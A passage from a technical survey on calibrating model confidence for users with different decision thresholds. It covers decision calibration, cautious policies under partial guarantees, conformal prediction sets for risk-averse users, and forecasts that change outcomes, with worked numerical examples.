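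Users can sometimes avoid the problem by asking about the decision itself. The manager could ask whether the elevator can safely hold more than six people. For a yes-or-no question, one calibrated probability describes the whole distribution, and the manager can apply a threshold to it. This works only if the user knows which distinction matters before asking and the developer has trained the model on questions of that kind.

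### Confidence in long answers

Some claims in a long answer can be more certain than others, so Wu and colleagues extend their method to individual claims. They suggest highlighting doubtful claims rather than replacing them with "I don't know", because replacing a step in a mathematical solution would make the rest hard to follow. They had no labels for individual steps, so they trained the confidence for each claim on whether the final answer was correct. With doubtful claims marked, their small model's gain on the logarithmic scale was 0.183, compared with 0.019 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

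A user cannot work out how likely a whole text is to be right from the confidence in each claim alone. If each of ten claims is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60% if they are independent, but it can be anywhere from 50% to 95% if they are not. A reader who can tolerate one mistake in a travel guide needs different information from an engineer whose calculation fails if any step is wrong.

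*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) scores a reader's forecasts rather than the claims in the text. After reading a text z, the reader answers a related question x with a forecast f(x, z). For example, a patient might read a page about a drug and then estimate the chance that it is unsafe to take with alcohol. The text is calibrated for that reader if the reader's forecasts are calibrated. The developer can train the language model on a proper loss applied to the forecasts, so the text can express doubt in ordinary words.

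This approach connects long texts to the rest of the theory, because readers can use their forecasts for any decision, whatever its threshold. It also assumes that users interpret the text as the reader in training does, and that their questions resemble the training questions. A text that is calibrated for a reader who takes "probably" to mean 80% will mislead one who takes it to mean 60%, and a false claim adds nothing to the loss if it affects none of the training questions.

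### A test across thresholds

Calibration error cannot show whether a model serves users with different stakes, since a constant confidence or deliberately wrong answers can bring it to zero. In *The ACUTE Protocol*, Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026) propose measuring utility at every threshold instead, on a scale from 0 for always making the wrong decision to 1 for always making the right one. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, the raw confidence of six models averaged 0.90 for users with thresholds below one third, but 0.54 for users with thresholds above two thirds. A classifier trained on the models' internal activations averaged 0.91 and 0.80. A kernel regression baseline had the same calibration error as the classifier but averaged 0.74 for the users with high thresholds.

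This scale can still overrate a cautious model. If half of the answers are right, a user with a threshold of 90% who trusts none of them scores 0.9. A stricter test would use the score from Terven and colleagues, in which always abstaining scores 0 and accepting every answer scores the model's accuracy minus the threshold. At each threshold, following the stated confidence should score higher than both policies and, on the same questions, nearly as high as a model or selector trained for that threshold. At a threshold of zero the score is the model's accuracy, so the test would also detect a model that had stopped trying to answer hard questions. The developer would need to repeat the test on subjects that were not in the training data. Terven and colleagues' selector beat both simple policies on TriviaQA, scoring 0.077 points per question at a threshold of 65% and 0.008 at 85%. On NQ-Open,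 it scored below zero at both thresholds.

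## When users can safely act on a report as if it were true

Whether users should act on a model's reports, adjust them or ignore them depends on what the developer can guarantee. If the reports are close to the true probabilities, acting on them is safe for everyone with bounded losses, but developers can rarely show that they are. A published quantile is the right action only for users whose losses match it. Users of an omnipredictor can act on its reports knowing that no benchmark rule would have been much better on average. Most models come with weaker guarantees, for example that their reports are right on average over all cases.

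### Preparing for the worst possible truth

*Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* works out what a cautious user should do with such a guarantee. Let q(p) be the frequency of the event among cases with report p. The guarantee is a list of tests. Each test is a function h of the report, and the errors must average to zero when weighted by it:

E[h(p)·(q(p) − p)] = 0.

If h is always 1, passing the test means the reports are right on average over all cases. If h is 1 for reports in some range and 0 elsewhere, it means they are right on average within that range. A fully calibrated model passes every possible test, so q(p) must equal p. A shorter list of tests allows many possible q, and the cautious user chooses the policy with the lowest worst-case expected loss across them.

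Suppose a model reports 10%, 30%, 60% and 80% equally often, and a user can pay 0.5 to avoid a loss of 1. If the reports are true, acting on them costs an average of 0.35. Now suppose the user knows only that the average report, 45%, matches how often the event happens overall. The event might happen every time the report is 10%, in 80% of cases when the report is 30%, and never otherwise. Acting on the reports would then cost an average of 0.70. Never taking the precaution always costs an average of 0.45, and no policy can do better if the event is 45% likely whatever the report. The cautious policy is therefore to ignore the reports and never take the precaution. Compared with acting on the reports, this costs 0.10 more if they are true and 0.25 less in the worst case.

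In general, the cautious policy is a best response to the worst possible q instead of to the report. A user who knew q would have an expected loss of G(q), where G is Savage's concave curve, so the worst q is the one that maximizes the average of G(q). Because G is concave, evening out q within a range never lowers that average. So when the tests are simple ranges, the worst q is constant within each range.

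| What the user knows about the reports | Best cautious policy |
|---|---|
| Right on average over all cases | Ignore them and respond to the overall average |
| Right on average within each of several ranges | Respond to the average report in the range |
| Errors average to zero when weighted by the report | Respond to an adjusted probability |
| Decision-calibrated for this user | Act on the report |
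| Fully calibrated | Act on the report |

### Why decision calibration is enough

Decision calibration requires the reports to be right on average within each range where the user takes the same action. For the user above, the reports below 50% must be right on average, and so must those above 50%. The paper's main theorem is that, when this condition holds, acting on the reports as if they were true is the best cautious policy.

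1. Within each range the user takes a single action, whose expected loss depends only on the average of q there. The guarantee fixes that average, so acting on the reports costs 0.35 under every possible truth.
2. One possible truth is that every report is exactly right.
3. If every report is right, no policy that uses only the reports can cost less than 0.35. Every other policy therefore has a worst case of at least 0.35.

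The conclusion still holds if the reports pass further calibration tests, because those tests rule out some possible truths but never the one in which the reports are right. A user with m actions needs only m tests. One model can pass the tests of many users at once. For example, 100 users with three actions each need at most 300 tests. If the reports pass the tests only to within ε, the worst-case loss from acting on them exceeds the best achievable worst-case loss by an amount of order m·L·ε, where L measures how strongly the user's loss depends on the outcome.

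The developer has to know the users' decision problems to write these tests, since covering every possible threshold would again take full calibration.

The best cautious policy can still lead to poor decisions. For example, the clinic described earlier, which has a threshold of 25%, would follow this policy by not treating a group with a reported risk of 10%, even if the group's actual risk were 30%. The guarantee does not reveal the error, and if the reported risk were correct, treating the group would add 0.15 to the average loss per patient. The clinic could find out whether the reported risk is correct only from records of its patients' outcomes.

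### Models trained only on squared error

Many models pass one test without any special effort. If a network's last layer is linear, training can multiply all its reports by a constant. When training has reached a minimum of the squared error, no such change helps, which implies that

E[p·(y − p)] = 0.

This is the test with h(p) = p. Many possible truths are consistent with it, so the cautious policy differs from acting on the report as if it were true. If the last layer has a constant term, the errors also average to zero, and a user who knew this could be less cautious.

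*Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* tested the cautious policy on two data sets, using small networks trained on squared error and assuming only the first condition. In the first data set, a bike-sharing company forecasts daily ridership y, scaled from 0 to 1, and sets its capacity a at 0.8, 1.0 or 1.2. It earns 0.9·a·y minus a cost of 0.02, 0.05 or 0.10, respectively. A company that acts directly on the forecast chooses the highest capacity whenever the forecast exceeds 28% of the maximum. In the second, an investor uses forecasts of Californian house values to choose between three levels of investment. With the costs in the paper, the highest level is never the best choice, so the investor effectively has two options.

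The researchers also calculated the changes in outcomes that would hurt each policy most while still satisfying the condition. The table gives average earnings, so higher is better.

| Data and conditions | Acting directly | Cautious policy |
|---|---|---|
| Bikes, normal | 0.474 | 0.463 |
| Bikes, shift worst for acting directly | 0.393 | 0.412 |
| Bikes, shift worst for the cautious policy | 0.402 | 0.410 |
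| Housing, normal | 0.216 | 0.207 |
| Housing, shift worst for acting directly | 0.155 | 0.166 |
| Housing, shift worst for the cautious policy | 0.160 | 0.164 |

For the bike company, caution does 0.011 worse than acting directly on the forecasts in normal conditions, and 0.019 better under the shift that is worst for acting directly. If these were the only two possibilities, caution would do better on average only if the shift had a probability above about 37%. For the investor, the threshold is 45%. The researchers designed these shifts to be as harmful as possible, and nobody has observed them, so a user with no particular reason to expect trouble would do better to act on the forecasts.

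### Adding noise to smoothly calibrated reports

The smooth calibration error is the largest average of ψ(p)·(y − p) over all functions ψ that lie between −1 and 1 and have a slope of at most 1. Smooth calibration is easier to measure than decision calibration, but because ψ can only change gradually, it can miss errors right at a user's threshold, as with the reports of 74.9% and 75.1%.

*The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2026) compares two models in a population where the event is certain for half the cases and impossible for the rest. The first model reports slightly more than 50% when the event is certain and slightly less when it is impossible. The second does the opposite. Both have a tiny smooth calibration error, yet someone who guesses whichever outcome the model reports as more likely is always right with the first model and always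 wrong with the second.

The remedy is to add random noise, spread evenly between −σ and σ, to each report before anyone acts on it. If σ is much larger than the models' distance from 50%, the user guesses almost at random and is wrong about half the time with either model. This halves the damage from the bad model but makes the good one useless.

In return, the user gets a guarantee for every bounded loss. Gopalan and colleagues prove that no reinterpretation of the noisy reports could reduce the user's loss by more than an amount of order

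σ + (smooth calibration error)/σ.

With noise, the chance that a user takes a given action changes gradually with the original report, at a rate of at most about 1/σ. The gradual tests can therefore detect the errors that matter to the user, though the error they allow is multiplied by 1/σ. The noise also moves each report by up to σ, which accounts for the first term of the bound. The two terms are equal when σ is the square root of the smooth calibration error. For an error of 0.0001, the noise is then at most one percentage point and the bound is of order 0.02.

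The comparison covers only other ways to use the noisy reports. A user who saw the bad model's original reports and knew to reverse them would never be wrong.

A developer can add the noise before publishing, so the guarantee does not depend on users adding it. But Hartline and colleagues prove that no way of processing the reports afterwards can guarantee better than this square-root rate. In sequential forecasting over T rounds, a developer who starts from smooth calibration therefore cannot guarantee an average regret below order T^(−1/3), while Hu and Wu's method, which is designed directly for decisions, comes close to T^(−1/2). Noise is mainly useful when the developer cannot retrain a finished model.

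### Losses that depend on more than the mean

Step 1 of the argument for decision calibration assumes that the expected loss from an action depends only on the average outcome. When a model reports a probability for every outcome, this holds for anyone who minimizes an expected loss, including someone who counts disasters very heavily. It can fail when the model reports only a mean, because even a correct mean may not tell the user which action is better. Suppose an investor values a payout at its square root and can choose between a certain 36, which is worth 6 to them, and a fund with a mean payout of 50. If the fund always pays 50, it is worth about 7.1, so the investor prefers the fund. If it pays 0 or 100 with equal probability, it is worth only 5, so the investor prefers the certain 36.

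The remedy, as with the sufficient statistics described earlier, is to report more quantities, such as the mean of the square root as well as the mean itself. *Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses* proves bounds on how much data this takes. If the outcome consists of d numbers, such as the quantities of d goods, the general bound grows exponentially with d. For one standard family of economic utility functions, those with a constant elasticity of substitution between goods, the bound grows only polynomially. Developers who know which family their users' losses belong to can therefore use much less data.

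A longer list also makes decision calibration harder to check. If users always choose the action that looks best, checking a report of m quantities requires at least about √m cases, according to a lower bound from Tang and colleagues. The number of cases needed does not depend on m if users instead choose each action with a probability proportional to e^(−β × expected loss). With β = 10, a user choosing between two actions picks the better one 73% of the time if their expected losses differ by 0.1, and 99.3% of the time if they differ by 0.5. This rule may describe hurried people quite well, but it doesn't describe a program that always chooses the action with the lower expected loss.

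### Prediction sets for risk-averse users

Some users want the highest utility they can count on with probability 1 − α, rather than the lowest expected loss. This is the value at risk that banks use, stated in terms of utility. For these users, Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, propose reporting a prediction set, a list of outcomes that contains the true one with probability at least 1 − α. The user then takes the action with the highest worst-case utility over the set (the max-min rule).

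Their main test uses chest X-rays and this table of utilities.

| True condition | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pneumonia | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Lung opacity | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

Suppose a patient has a 70% probability of being normal, 20% of having COVID-19, 8% of having pneumonia and 2% of having lung opacity. The expected utility is 7.0 for taking no action and 5.2 for ordering more tests, so a risk-neutral hospital takes no action. For α = 0.1, "normal or COVID-19" is a valid prediction set. The worst-case utility within that set is 0 for taking no action and 4 for ordering more tests, so a risk-averse hospital orders the tests.

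These users do as well with a prediction set as with a list of probabilities, even though the set contains less information. If some action yields at least 4 with probability 90%, the outcomes where it yields at least 4 form a valid prediction set. The max-min rule applied to that set then also guarantees at least 4.

A form of conformal prediction builds the sets. It starts from any model's probabilities and tunes a single number on held-out cases until the sets contain the true outcome often enough. The guarantee holds however bad the model is, as long as new cases resemble the held-out ones. A bad model lowers the guaranteed utility, which warns the user, whereas a user who best-responds to the model's probabilities gets no such warning.

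In the X-ray test, best responses to a calibrated model had the highest average utility, but they meant taking no action in over 60% of COVID-19 cases. With α = 0.02, the max-min rule cut this to below 10% and lowered average utility by less than 5%. In a test on film recommendations, the rule recommended 75% fewer films that users had rated 1 or 2, but lowered average utility by 15%.

#### Is it aversion to risk or the wrong losses?

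A hospital that finds a 60% miss rate intolerable may have the wrong utilities in its table. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (Wang and Dobriban, 2026) converts the utilities into losses and multiplies the losses from serious mismatches, such as sending a COVID-19 patient home, by ten. For the patient above, the expected loss is then 29.8 with no action and 4.8 with more tests, so a risk-neutral hospital would also order the tests.

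They also object that the max-min rule ignores everything outside the set. If the true outcome can fall outside with probability α, the worst possible expected loss of an action is

worst loss inside + α × (worst loss outside − worst loss inside),

where the second term counts only if the loss outside is larger. Suppose α is 0.1 and the set contains only "normal". The max-min rule says to do nothing, which has no loss inside the set but a loss of up to 100 outside it, so the formula gives 10. More tests have a loss of 6 inside the set and less outside, so the formula gives 6 and favors the tests.

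When Wang and Dobriban repeated the X-ray test with the original losses, their rule had a slightly higher average loss than the max-min rule but made fewer critical mistakes. With the larger losses, the max-min rule did much worse as α grew, while their rule almost eliminated critical mistakes and had an average loss nearly as low as that of best responses to a calibrated model. These results are a reason to state the losses accurately rather than choose α, at least for a hospital that can say how bad each mistake is.

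Other users may care about the average of the worst outcomes, known in bank regulation as expected shortfall. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Control* (2026) uses held-out cases to certify, with a chosen level of confidence, that a decision policy keeps this average below a target. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) starts from a set of plausible probability distributions and gives decision rules that range from minimizing the expected loss to minimizing the worst possible loss.

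*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that risk aversion makes little sense for someone who knows that the reports will be calibrated, because the total result of many decisions is then predictable. Only imprecise predictions, which give a range of probabilities, leave the total uncertain enough for risk aversion to matter. This argument is convincing for a hospital that treats thousands of people and cares about the total, but not for a patient facing one operation, because calibration does not make a single outcome more predictable.

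Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, matches probabilities to risk-neutral users and suitable sets to users who want a guaranteed level of utility. Such sets are hard for a developer to supply when the users are unknown, because the best set depends on the user's utilities and on α. Kiyani and colleagues leave open whether a single report could serve many risk-averse users. For now, the developer can publish probabilities, and a clinic with its own held-out cases can use them to build sets.

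### Extra information, subgroups and new populations

The theorem on decision calibration compares only policies that depend on the report alone. Suppose patients with a reported risk of 20% do have that risk on average, but a clinic's blood test divides them into two equal groups with risks of 5% and 35%. If the clinic's treatment threshold is 30% and it acts on the report, it treats none of them. Treating the higher-risk group would lower its expected loss by 0.05 per patient treated.

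If the developer has the test results, a stronger condition called decision cross-calibration can help. It comes from *Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses* and requires reports to be right on average for each combination of the action a user takes and the action an alternative policy recommends. Checking the reports against the policy "treat if the blood test is positive" would reveal the error, because patients who test positive but whom the clinic leaves untreated have a reported risk of 20% and an actual risk of 35%. If only the clinic has the results, it must use its own records to estimate the risk for each combination of report and result.

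All these guarantees are also averages over cases. Prediction sets that contain the true condition for 95% of patients might contain it for all of the easiest 90% and only half of the other 10%. No method can use a finite sample to guarantee the same coverage for every individual, but Kiyani and colleagues note that their results extend to groups the developer names in advance.

A model that is right on average may no longer be when the population changes. Kim and Perdomo (2022), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, adapt a condition called universal adaptability, which requires the guarantee to hold under every reweighting of the population in a chosen collection. Suppose 20% of the training patients are over 65, but 60% are at a new hospital. The average at the new hospital is then the training average with each patient over 65 given a weight of 3 and everyone else a weight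 of 1/2. If the model's errors average to zero under these weights, it is right on average at the new hospital, even without any data from there. This works only if patients with the same features have the same risk in both places. If a new variant of a disease changes that risk, reweighting old records can't account for it.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

In the cases so far, the user's action doesn't affect the event. *Performative Prediction* (2023) traces the problem of forecasts that change the outcomes they predict to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who thought that economic forecasts necessarily invalidate themselves because people react to them. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a forecaster can in principle find a forecast that comes true after people have reacted. For example, if publishing a forecast F makes the probability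 of an epidemic 0.9 − 0.6F, then a forecast of 56.25% is correct because publishing it makes the probability 56.25%.

But such a forecast may not exist. In an example from *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), a government imposes social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many COVID-19 cases exceeds 50%, and distancing always prevents them. A forecast above 50% therefore prevents the cases, while a forecast of 50% or less lets them happen, so every forecast is wrong. The solution is to issue two forecasts, 100% without distancing and 0% with it. Both are correct, and they give the government the information it needs. The forecast of 56.25% would come true without showing whether distancing works.

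Kim and Perdomo build a version of omniprediction on this idea. Their model reports p(x, a), the probability of the outcome for a case with features x if the user takes action a. Each user chooses the action with the lowest expected loss, and acting on the report does not make it outdated because it already includes the action's effect. Suppose tutoring raises one student's chance of graduating from 40% to 45% and another's from 60% to 80%. A school should tutor only the second student if tutoring costs a tenth of the value it places on a graduation, and both if it costs a thirtieth. A conventional warning system that flags everyone below 50% would pick only the first.

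They prove that, for any collection of bounded losses and any benchmark class, there is a model that lets each user do nearly as well as the best benchmark rule for their loss. The model need not be much more complex than the losses and rules, even if the true probabilities are extremely complex. The losses can conflict completely, as when one user wants to bring about an outcome that another wants to prevent. But the training time grows in proportion to the number of losses, so their algorithm needs a list of them.

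*Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) does something similar for risk-averse users, with a separate prediction set for each action.

Kim and Perdomo's method covers effects on the outcome but not on the features or on who is in the population. For example, it does not account for loan applicants who change their behavior to get a better score. It also needs training data from randomly assigned actions. A school that has always tutored its weakest students has no records of how such students do without it, and may be unwilling to withhold tutoring to find out.
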